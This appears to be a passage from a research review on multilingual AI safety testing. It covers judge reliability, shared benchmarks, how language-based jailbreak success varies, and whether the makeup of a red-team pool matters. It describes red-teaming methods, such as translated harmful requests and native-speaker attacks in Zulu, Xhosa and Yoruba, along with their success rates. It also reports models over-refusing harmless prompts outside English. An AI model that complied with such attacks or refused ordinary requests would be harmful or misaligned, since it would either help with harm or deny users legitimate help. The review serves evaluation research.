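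Annotators make mistakes too. Many languages had few reviewers, and some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they looked at the same response again. Annotators could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have raised agreement. For the third exercise, the institutes left the verdicts off the main annotation sheet and used two model judges instead of one.

Agreement was much lower in this exercise. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues found that the judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both were stricter in Mandarin. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but judging an agent is probably harder because the judge has to assess a series of actions as well as the final answer.

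Other researchers have had better results with ordinary conversations. Several report Cohen's kappa, which is similar to the Fleiss's kappa that Anthropic used but compares only two judges. A value of 1 again means perfect agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.84 for Hindi, 0.84 for Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi for a choice between safe and unsafe. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 responses that GPT-4o had sorted into four categories, and the average kappa across languages was 0.63. For models that take images as well as text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92% over ten languages, but that average could hide low agreement in one or two of them.

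Lee and colleagues offer a fairer standard because they also measured how well two people agreed. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.87 on 1,489 questions about responses in ROK-FORTRESS. The best panel of three model judges, chosen from 2,024 combinations, reached 0.74 against the annotators' shared verdict. Model judges were therefore useful but clearly worse than a second person.

A panel that worked well in English could also do worse in another language. Lee and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1. The best panel for the original English prompts scored 0.88 on them but 0.75 on the fully Korean versions. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check model judges separately in each language and cultural context before relying on them. Each new language therefore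 needs at least a few competent annotators, however many responses the software will score.

### Shared benchmarks with partners in Asia

If every developer had to find its own translators and annotators, much of the saving from automation would disappear. A shared benchmark lets many developers use the same translations and annotations. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, used its AILuminate test to supply most of the prompts for the second joint exercise. It is now extending AILuminate beyond English, French and limited Chinese.

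Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the work involves institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* names them as the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, Seoul National University, Yonsei University, the Korea AI Safety Institute, and Singapore's IMDA with its AI Verify Foundation. IMDA and the Madras institute are therefore helping to build automated tests as well as recruiting red-teamers. Staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind lead the project.

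The partners adapt AILuminate's 12 categories of harm to their own regions and write prompts that combine text with pictures. In one example from Singapore, a user asks whether to give a clock to a Chinese colleague who is retiring. A good response would warn that "giving a clock" sounds like a Chinese phrase for attending someone's funeral. Encouraging the gift would not break any general safety rule, and an English-speaking tester would probably see nothing wrong with it.

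By March 2026 the partners had written and checked more than 7,000 prompts from four places, according to MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026). MLCommons hoped to reach at least six regions in East and South Asia. Such a benchmark keeps some of the local knowledge that a national exercise would collect, and developers can reuse it for each new model.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) has a similar design. Six regional teams write image-and-text prompts based on local laws, religions and social norms. Experts check the translations, and a model judges the responses. People who know the language and culture also rate a sample of them.

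However, the teams write the prompts in English and then translate them into local languages. This makes comparison easier, but it may lose wording a local person would have chosen, such as the colloquial Malay that was so effective in Singapore's 2026 exercise. MLCommons also wants to include examples first written in regional dialects, which would address part of the problem.

### Which jobs native speakers get

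In the joint exercises, institutes contributed to the same automated tests in different ways. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the published role of each member institute in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada mainly translated, annotated and analysed responses, and the published reports do not show either of them running a model. Canada's role suggests that national wealth is not the only reason for the difference. It is unclear from the reports whether the two countries chose these roles.

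Kenya did more in the third exercise, where it wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues also point out that no Indian institute belonged to the network, although the exercise tested Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which model judges did worst.

Native speakers can correct mistakes in a test when they translate or annotate it, and can raise harms that nobody else had considered when they write the source material. An organiser can save money by automating prompt delivery and much of the scoring without losing either contribution, but a project that hires native speakers only to check translations will have the same weakness on local harms as MultiJail.

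Specialist subjects make the choice harder. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing a model's knowledge of weapons or advanced cyberattacks requires both native fluency and subject expertise, which few people combine. It also recommends that native speakers do adversarial testing in their own languages. The Forum's industry brief starts from the impossibility of fully testing 7,000 languages, but it doesn't propose leaving red-teaming to software.

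## Safety outside English: what translated tests show and what native speakers add

The usual argument for paying native speakers instead of only running translated prompts dates from 2023, when GPT-4 gave harmful help far more often in languages such as Zulu than in English. If newer models no longer show that difference, organisers can recruit mainly for local knowledge. Otherwise, they also need speakers who can look for familiar dangers, such as help with weapons, in languages that developers have barely tested.

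### The gap in recent models

Many models still have weaker safeguards outside English, though the differences tend to be smaller than in 2023. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 9.3% across those five languages. All five rates are lower than GPT-4's in any single low-resource language in 2023, although the requests were different.

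A model can also be less helpful outside English, which a count of harmful responses doesn't show. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One refused fewer unsafe prompts outside English. The other refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it also refused between 13.0% and 23.7% of harmless prompts in the other languages, compared with 6.4% in English.

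A model's poor grasp of a language can hide weak safeguards, as Thailand's team noticed in Singapore. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya 101's harmful response rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but only because the model understood so little Yoruba. In the same paper, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar rates in both languages.

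Llama 3.1 8B also had a lower rate in Yoruba, by 23 points, for the same reason. In the *Translational Note*, however, the same model gave unsafe responses in Yoruba and none in English. That test left out requests for copyrighted text because they measured ability instead of safety, since the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Two translated tests can therefore show gaps in opposite directions, depending on what they ask for.

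### Separating the causes of a failure

A model might have a higher harmful response rate in Swahili because its safety training did not carry over, because Swahili is hard for every model, or because of a few strange prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* using item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the candidates are AI systems, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

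The study tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) on the 315 MultiJail prompts in all ten of the dataset's languages. It ran the models with up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total, and repeated every prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and in a sample of 300 its verdicts matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

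The method estimates the probability of a safe response as follows:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 50%. "Difficulty" in the table means how hard it is to respond safely.

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | The system's general robustness | System |
| δ (delta) | How much its robustness in a language differs from its robustness in English | System and language |
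| β (beta) | The prompt's difficulty in English | Prompt |
| γ (gamma) | The extra difficulty of a language across all prompts | Language |
| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Prompt and language |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the prompt separates robust systems from weak ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose an invented system has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 1. In English, the part in square brackets is 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of a safe response. In a language with δ = −0.5 and γ = 0.3, it is 0.7, which gives a 67% chance. If there is also a gap specific to that prompt in that language, with τ = 2, it is −1.3 and the chance falls to 21%.

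A single failure can't show which term is responsible, so the estimates depend on comparing many systems on the same prompts. If most systems handle a prompt safely in English but fail on it in Thai, while doing well on other Thai prompts, the calculation assigns the difference to τ. Zhang and colleagues assumed that most of these gaps were close to zero, and fixed the scale using the 40 prompts with the most similar results across languages.

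In simulations, this way of choosing the 40 prompts worked well when translation made some prompts harder and others easier, but it did worse than random selection when translation made half the prompts harder and none easier. A fault shared by many translations could therefore make the language itself seem difficult.

After adjusting for the overall effect of each language, 44% of the prompts outside those 40 were still harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Systems also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing and sometimes complying with the same prompt, so a test that uses each prompt only once can easily miss a failure.

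Zhang and colleagues then hid one language at a time and predicted its results from the others. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen safe response received a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The predictions scored 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These predictions couldn't use τ, because estimating it for a language requires testing in that language. When the researchers hid random results instead of a whole language, including τ raised the score from 0.887 to 0.939.

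The study's most useful result for recruitment is that a developer can predict much of a model's behaviour in an untested language from tests in other languages, but not which prompts will fail only in that language.

### Where English was the weakest language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest harmful response rate of the ten languages. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Different settings of one model behave similarly, so there are fewer than 22 independent cases. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration per model, English had the highest rate for 6 of the 16 models.

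Grok accounts for most of the effect. It failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Its versions that don't reason before answering failed on 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek failed on about 3% of prompts across languages, so how its languages rank matters much less in practice.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali because it had not understood the question. They found signs of incomprehension in about 4% of its Javanese responses and fewer than 2% of its Swahili and Bengali ones. Excluding these responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point. In a sample they read themselves, the models had complied in detail in English and briefly refused in the low-resource language.

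Another possibility is that prompts written in English work best in English, as seems to have happened with the Korean translations in ROK-FORTRESS. Zhang and colleagues doubt this because it should have affected every model family. They also repeated the analysis on XSafety, a test set with machine translations, and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations had joined the list and eight Grok ones had dropped out. Whether a model is weakest in English seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

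The other 39 configurations did worst in another language, often Swahili or Javanese for GPT models. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their developers have since released newer ones. The study shows that organisers can't assume English is the safest language for every model, but not that safeguards now work equally well in every language.

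### What native speakers found in the translations

Native speakers translated MultiJail, but other reviewers still found problems in 11% of the translations they checked. Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all 315 prompts in their language. Of these 945 translations, the raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66.

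Some errors removed the harm. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and a question about selling illegal drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging somebody's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

All three translations were among the cases where the models' responses scored much less safe than the English results predicted. Part of the apparent failure may therefore be models answering a milder question. Responses to the Bengali question about warming a car scored as safe only 43% of the time, and a reader who didn't know Bengali would probably conclude from that figure that safeguards against car theft were weak in the language.

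Across all prompts, bad translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered more among the 50 prompts with the largest gaps, where six had severe translation errors, compared with about two expected by chance. A developer that checks only the most surprising results would therefore catch many of the worst translation errors with little effort.

The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations. In 12, they saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a request for somebody's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. In five of those 12, the wording seemed to them less threatening, less specific or different in formality. Only one person per language judged this small sample, so the results suggest an explanation for the gaps but don't establish it.

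Some of the prompts were questionable safety tests even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. A model that answers this question helpfully may score as unsafe, and correcting the Bengali translation would not change that.

Researchers increasingly include checks of this kind when they build tests. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, annotators checked machine translations for unnatural phrasing and for prompts that had become harmful or harmless in translation. But native speakers also made the errors in MultiJail, so someone other than the translator should do the review.

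### Why another study found much higher failure rates

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, counting only requests that a model had handled safely in English. When these requests were translated, the models failed to handle them safely at mean rates of 21.9% to 44.4%. This seems at first to conflict with the fact that some models are more dangerous in English.

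Both results can be true because Migone's measure counts only failures on requests that the model handled safely in English. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, handles 60 safely and fails on 40. In another language, it fails on 15 of the 60 and 15 of the 40. Migone's measure would exclude the 40 and give a failure rate of 15 out of 60, or 25%. But the model failed 40 times in English and only 30 times in the other language, so Zhang and colleagues would class it as more vulnerable in English.

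Randomness also raises this kind of rate. If a model gives a harmful response one time in ten in every language, a tenth of the requests it handled safely in English will fail on the next attempt, even in English. Repeating the English prompts would show how much of the 21.9% to 44.4% comes from chance. Zhang and colleagues' ten repetitions serve a similar purpose.

Migone's measure is still useful for security. Someone who has been refused in English and has a translation tool wants to know whether another language will work, and doesn't care about requests that would have succeeded in English anyway. For a Yoruba speaker who never uses English, the overall rate in Yoruba matters more.

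The studies also differ in the models and languages they cover. Only three of MultiJail's ten languages are low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), while Migone covered many that have far less text online. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier account of Migone's research. According to Welo Data, the researchers took prompts from existing test sets, translated them with commercial software, checked a sample and used another program to judge the responses. Unsafe response rates rose by 20 to 25 points outside English in the most affected models and by less than 6 points in some others, which were unsafe in every language.

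Migone is a vice-president of Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and evaluations, according to the company's 2026 press release. The company therefore benefits commercially if developers believe the gap is large. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes independent replication more valuable.

Migone reports two weaknesses. First, failures were concentrated in certain language families, but some of those languages also had degenerate translations, so it is hard to tell whether weak safeguards or garbled prompts caused the failures. However, the families ranked differently from model to model, and this result held in every check. Second, nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone switched between three ways of calculating the same rate from the same responses.

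Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with rankings. When they ranked their configurations by estimated robustness instead of harmful response rate, 43% moved by at least ten places. A company choosing a model for use in Nigeria should not rely on the model's place in either ranking.

### Human testers compared with machine translation

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared automated conversations that used machine translation with conversations held by native speakers. The harmful response rate averaged 59.8% for the automated conversations and 75.8% for the human ones. Marx and Dunaiski took the gap as evidence that poor translation had lowered the automated rate.

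| Language | Automated | Human testers | Difference in points | Number of testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 | 3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 | 3 |
| Zulu (isiZulu) | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 | 3 |
| Xhosa (isiXhosa) | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 | 3 |
| Swahili (Kiswahili) | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 | 1 |

The English results undermine that explanation. English prompts needed no translation, yet human testers raised the rate by 15 points, more than the average gain of 11.5 points in the four African languages. Only Afrikaans gained more than English, even though its machine translations were already the best of the four.

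Other differences between the two experiments could explain much of the gain. The human testers could respond to what a model had just written, while the software sent prompts prepared in advance. The automated average covers seven models, but the human average covers only three and excludes the most resistant one. The testers also judged whether their own conversations had produced something harmful.

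The headline figures also overstate the gain. Weighting each language equally gives an average of 72.1% for the human testers, which reduces the gain from 16 points to about 12. The paper's conclusion reports much larger improvements for Xhosa and Zulu than its results table does.

Translation clearly affected the results to some extent. In Xhosa and Zulu, the automated conversations produced more irrelevant or nonsensical responses, so their lower harmful response rates probably don't mean that the safeguards were stronger. But the study can't show how many points a native speaker adds by improving the language alone. Researchers could measure this by having native speakers correct the machine translations, then sending both versions to the same models with the same software.

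Individual testers' success rates varied widely, from 29% to 79% among the three Zulu speakers and from 37% to 74% among the three Xhosa speakers. The ranges were narrower for the Afrikaans testers (87% to 91%) and the English testers (79% to 94%). If Marx and Dunaiski had found only the least successful Zulu speaker, they might have concluded that people were worse than software. The single Swahili tester's gain of one point could reflect that person's skill, the language or both.

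### How many speakers, and for which languages

The number of speakers to recruit depends on whether the organiser wants to find failures or measure how common they are. The three Zulu rates imply a standard deviation of 25 to 29 points. If other Zulu speakers varied as much, an average from three of them would typically be wrong by about 15 points, from ten by about 9, and from thirty by about 5. These figures are rough because they are based on three people, but they suggest that five red-teamers per country, as in Singapore's exercise, are too few to rank countries or languages.

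Finding failures takes fewer people, because one good tester can expose a problem that the others missed. Organisers can't know in advance who that will be, so three testers per language is a sensible minimum, and they should add more if new testers keep finding new failures. They also need a translator and a separate reviewer for any fixed test, and annotators who don't judge their own conversations. A few English speakers should test the same models under the same rules. Without that comparison, the 13-point gain in Zulu would have seemed to come from knowing the language.

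Choosing languages is harder, because the amount of text available online is only a rough guide to safety. *Minionese* (2026) sorts 18 languages into four tiers by resources and reports a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in all three models it covers. But in MultiJail, the share of prompts with unusual gaps was in the same range for Bengali as for better-resourced languages, and well below the shares for Swahili and Javanese.

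Language families may help organisers decide how to spend a limited budget. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. A developer that already has Czech testers will therefore probably learn more by adding Yoruba speakers than Polish ones. Welo Data reports the highest odds of unsafe responses in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, which are mainly spoken in Africa. Bad translations may account for some of that, so developers need native speakers to find out whether the problem is real.

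Translated tests are good enough for choosing which languages to recruit for first. A developer can run the same prompts several times in many languages, together with harmless requests, and count nonsensical responses separately from refusals. It can then start recruiting for languages in which harmful responses are common, answers vary between attempts, or the product has many users. Native speakers should review the most surprising results before anyone treats them as failures.

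If a model barely understands a language, organisers should test it again in that language with each major release, even if its harmful response rate is low. A later version may write the language fluently, but its safeguards may not have improved at the same pace.

Organisers should also ask which language people use with the model. Compared with English, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful response rate was lower in Yoruba but 12 points higher in Nigerian Pidgin. An organiser who recruited only Yoruba speakers to test that model in Nigeria would have missed the higher rate in Pidgin.

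## Whether the make-up of a pool changes which harms are found

After choosing a language, an organiser still has to decide which speakers to recruit. A lecturer and a market trader in Kano may both speak Hausa but find different problems with a model. People who argue for diverse pools often treat three claims as one: that people from different backgrounds write different tests, that they notice different failures, and that they rate the same failure differently.

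If people's backgrounds change the tests they write, organisers need a varied group of red-teamers. If background changes only what people notice in a response, a uniform group could write the tests and a varied group could read the responses. If it changes only the ratings they give, wider recruitment won't uncover new harms, though it may change which ones a developer fixes.

### The evidence each claim needs

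To show that different groups write different tests, researchers would have to give two groups the same instructions, time and models, then compare what each group asked about. PLACES and Adversarial Nibbler differed in all three, so comparing them can't show whether who wrote the tests made a difference.

Noticing requires a different test, in which both groups read the same responses, some with a known problem and some without, before anyone points out the problems. The harmless responses are needed because a person who objects to everything would otherwise seem good at noticing problems. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes many cases in which ordinary users raised awareness of the kind of biased behaviour that formal audits often struggle to detect. These cases suggest that people learn what is wrong with a product by using it, but they don't show how much the users missed or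 whether auditors would have found the same problems in as many hours.

To compare two groups' ratings, researchers need both groups to understand the problem before rating how serious it is. Even then, one group's average may be higher because its members are stricter about everything. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate each rater's general strictness and check whether the rater departs from it when a comment targets a particular group. The raters in that study were language models, and 82 of the 126 possible departures were statistically significant. Researchers could apply the same calculation to people.

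### STAR, an early test of matching

In January 2024, Google DeepMind ran an experiment that touched on all three claims. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports that 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model and 286 people annotated them, with many people doing both jobs. Everyone lived in the United States and worked in English, so the experiment concerns race, gender and professional knowledge within one country.

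Software wrote the instructions for each conversation from randomly chosen values, which specified the safety rule to test, how forceful to be and what kind of use to imitate. The red-teamer chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both.

The instructions had a large effect on what people tested. Weidinger and colleagues sorted nearly 4,000 STAR conversations by subject, along with similar numbers of conversations from Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON security conference. Conversations about race and gender bias, racism or demographic hate made up 51% of the STAR sample, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. Red-teamers in the other two exercises had looser instructions and tended to test subjects such as crime, passwords and personal data. The models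 and rules also differed between exercises, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

None of the three exercises closely matched what real users complained about. Requests for everyday advice and recommendations made up 30% of a sample of conversations that users had flagged, but 1% of STAR's conversations. Precise instructions help an organiser cover the subjects it has thought of, but they can draw attention away from others.

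Naming combined groups revealed a pattern that a simpler design would have missed. The model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-White women, even though it was not significantly more likely to do so about any one race or gender.

Weidinger and colleagues assigned half the tests about each group to its members (the in-group) and half to other people (the out-group) to see whether members made better red-teamers. In-group red-teamers got the model to break the rule they were testing in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for out-group red-teamers. In-group red-teamers got it to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for the out-group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

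This is the most direct evidence on whether insiders are more successful red-teamers, and it shows no clear advantage for them. But the instructions specified which group and which rule everyone should test, so insiders had little choice about what to ask, and knowing what to ask about may be their main advantage. Two groups can also have the same success rate while finding quite different failures.

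### How the STAR annotators differed

Two annotators from the group under discussion normally rated each conversation about hate speech or stereotypes. Medical professionals or fact-checkers rated conversations about medical subjects and matters of public debate. For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues also gave some of the conversations about demographic groups to annotators from outside those groups.

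In-group annotators judged that the model had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for out-group annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The combined result is less clear. The in-group figure is 45%, but the out-group figure is 30% in the paper's text and 38% or 39% in its tables. The table figures are also puzzling, because a combined rate should not be lower than the rates for both of its parts. The separate results are safer to rely on, and they show a moderate difference for hate speech and little or none for stereotypes.

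The two groups also mostly rated different conversations. Only 17% of conversations had annotators from both groups, while 59% had only in-group annotators and 24% had only out-group ones. If the conversations were similar on average, the difference probably still reflects the annotators, but it is weaker evidence than if both groups had rated the same responses.

The annotators' written reasons suggest that they applied different standards and also noticed different things. In-group annotators more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype. Out-group annotators were more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a prejudiced remark by the user, and more likely to accept a response because it contained a disclaimer. Weidinger and colleagues found these patterns by reading a sample of the reasons and did not report how common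 each one was.

When two annotators were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third person from the same group or profession arbitrated. The arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating with reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. Most arbitrators accepted part of each side's argument. One considered a list of controversial women, all conservatives, and concluded that the selection was probably a coincidence.

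Agreement among annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, which is interpreted much like kappa. They disagreed partly because they were unsure whether a story that depicts prejudice also promotes it, and whether to blame a model for something a red-teamer had pushed it into. Questions like these have little to do with annotators' backgrounds, and clearer rules could settle them without changing the pool.

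### What later studies add about ratings

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, made a cleaner comparison by giving the same 1,000 images from Adversarial Nibbler to a deliberately balanced set of 637 raters. The raters came from 30 groups defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and people from at least 20 of the groups rated each image.

The differences were real but modest. When a Black rater and a White rater each scored how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher score was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. These probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52 when raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image. The groups therefore had fairly similar ideas of what would offend others, even where their own reactions differed.

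Rastogi and colleagues then simulated small panels of five raters, about the size a company might use. Of the 450 images about bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 5% or 6%) that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

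The earlier raters, Adversarial Nibbler's professionals, missed many bias cases that the larger group found harmful. Quaye and colleagues suspected that the raters' backgrounds were the reason, but nobody had recorded their demographics. Training in safety policy could equally have taught the raters to overlook anything the policy didn't mention.

Identity mattered much less in a second study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. The raters' personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, but race and ethnicity did not predict ratings on their own.

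The figure for traits is low partly because the study used prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts were therefore bound to account for much of the variation. Few people of any background would disagree about the extremes. Still, the result is a reason not to recruit by ethnicity alone, since the experience that matters may be something else, such as having been harassed.

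### Evidence about what insiders notice

*DisaBench*, by Microsoft staff (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), examines a kind of harm that people without disabilities may not see at all. Its 175 prompts about disability draw on workshops with more than 100 disabled people, and four annotators with disabilities judged 525 responses from three models. In one case, a person who felt unsafe leaving home asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A full list looks helpful, but it feeds the anxiety of somebody with agoraphobia.

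In *DisaBench*, two automated filters flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that the annotators considered harmful. A fifth person, who had red-teaming expertise but no personal experience of disability, settled 143 disputes, calling 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe. The paper presents these decisions as evidence that outsiders miss subtle harms. This evidence is weak because each dispute began with one vote on each side, so even a well-informed insider might have called about half of the responses safe. One person's decisions also can't represent outsiders in general.

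The insiders often disagreed with each other. Their average agreement on whether a response was harmful was a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, and only 0.09 for responses that might express pity. One annotator typically rated the prompts 2 out of 5 and another 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, so this looks like a difference in strictness. The similar ranking is hard to reconcile with another finding, that each annotator gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own disability, because people who rank the categories alike can't differ much in which ones they rate highest.

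One disabled tester is a poor substitute for several with different disabilities, because a person who uses a wheelchair may have no more insight into a blind user's problems than anyone else.

### Red-teaming by the targets of a stereotype

In South Korea, many employers and families look down on people who attended regional universities outside Seoul, known by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. The prejudice is easy to mistake for a fair judgement of ability because university admission depends on exam results, though family income and place of residence also affect who gets in. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to test whether chatbots repeated this prejudice.

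The researchers advertised on two Korean online communities, and 117 people showed interest. Applicants described their own experiences of the stereotype and completed a trauma screening questionnaire. The researchers excluded seven whose answers suggested a risk of being traumatised again. The 20 participants, mostly in their twenties, had a short lesson on AI bias and then 45 minutes to test a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT.

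The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, built a test around how parents in a competitive neighbourhood talk about tutors from regional universities. Others based tests on job interviews, family meals and blind dates.

Participants identified harmful behaviour 139 times in 81 responses. Most often, in 35 cases, a chatbot assumed that students at regional universities are inferior. In another 27 cases, a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Sometimes it advised the user to overcome the problem through personal effort, and participants consistently judged this harmful. Someone who had never faced the prejudice might have read it as sensible career advice. In 17 cases, a chatbot added prejudices that the participant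 had not mentioned.

The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether other people would have found less harm. One participant argued that someone who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask deeper questions, and that may be right. But participants scored their own attempts. To take part, they also had to have felt hurt by the stereotype before, which may have made them quicker than other regional graduates to call a response harmful.

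Automated judges might also underrate the harm of this kind of prejudice. *StereoTales* (2026) compares harm ratings by 23 language models with those of 247 people in the UK. The models rated stereotypes about education, income and living in a city or the countryside as less harmful than the people did, and gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful. The gaps were small, at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and UK raters may not share Korean views of university rank.

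### The psychological cost

Participants answered the same questionnaires before and after the 45 minutes. Distress rose with an effect size of 1.08, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Negative emotions rose by almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (0.71) and thought less well of their group and its standing (0.47). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

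Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Participants described a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some began to believe what they read. "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. These participants took the chatbot's answers for the honest opinion of Korean society because it had learned from so many people's writing.

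Succeeding made this worse for some participants, because it meant the chatbot had insulted people like them. One was angry at having succeeded too well. Failing could be comforting, for example when a chatbot refused to repeat the stereotype and explained why it was wrong. But the only participant who failed every time had repeatedly drawn on painful experiences and felt ashamed of trying to make the chatbot call regional students inferior.

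Most participants still valued the work and would do it again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They were proud of using knowledge that other people lacked, and hoped to protect others from the same treatment.

Without a comparison group, Kim and colleagues could not tell how much of the distress came from being the target of the insults and how much came from reading insults of any kind. They did not follow up with participants, so the effects may have faded within hours or lasted much longer. The screening also excluded the people at greatest risk, so an organiser that recruits without such screening could do more harm.

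### How much a few insiders could add

A calculation with invented figures shows why even a few insiders might matter. Suppose a model has one local harm and each of 50 outsiders has a 0.5% chance of spotting it. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, so the pool finds it 22% of the time.

Now replace ten of the outsiders with insiders who each have a 10% chance. The pool misses the harm only if the 40 remaining outsiders and the ten insiders all miss it:

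P(found) = 1 − (0.995⁴⁰ × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.71

The pool now finds the harm 71% of the time, though it is no larger. The organiser would need about 250 people to match that rate with outsiders alone.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the next person is equally likely to spot the harm whether or not the previous person did. That assumption fails when recruits share a background. Ten students from one college may all know about local wedding customs but not about a fishing taboo on the coast. In the extreme case, either all ten would spot the harm or none would, so the group would be no more likely to find it than one student alone.

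| Invented pool of 50 | Chance of finding the harm |
|---|---|
| 50 outsiders | 22% |
| 40 outsiders and ten insiders with identical knowledge | 26% |
| 40 outsiders and two sets of five insiders, with identical knowledge within each set | 34% |
| 40 outsiders and ten independent insiders | 71% |

Real pools will fall between the extremes. The table suggests that an organiser with ten places for insiders should fill them with people from several towns, occupations and age groups, because a tenth student from the same college may add almost nothing.

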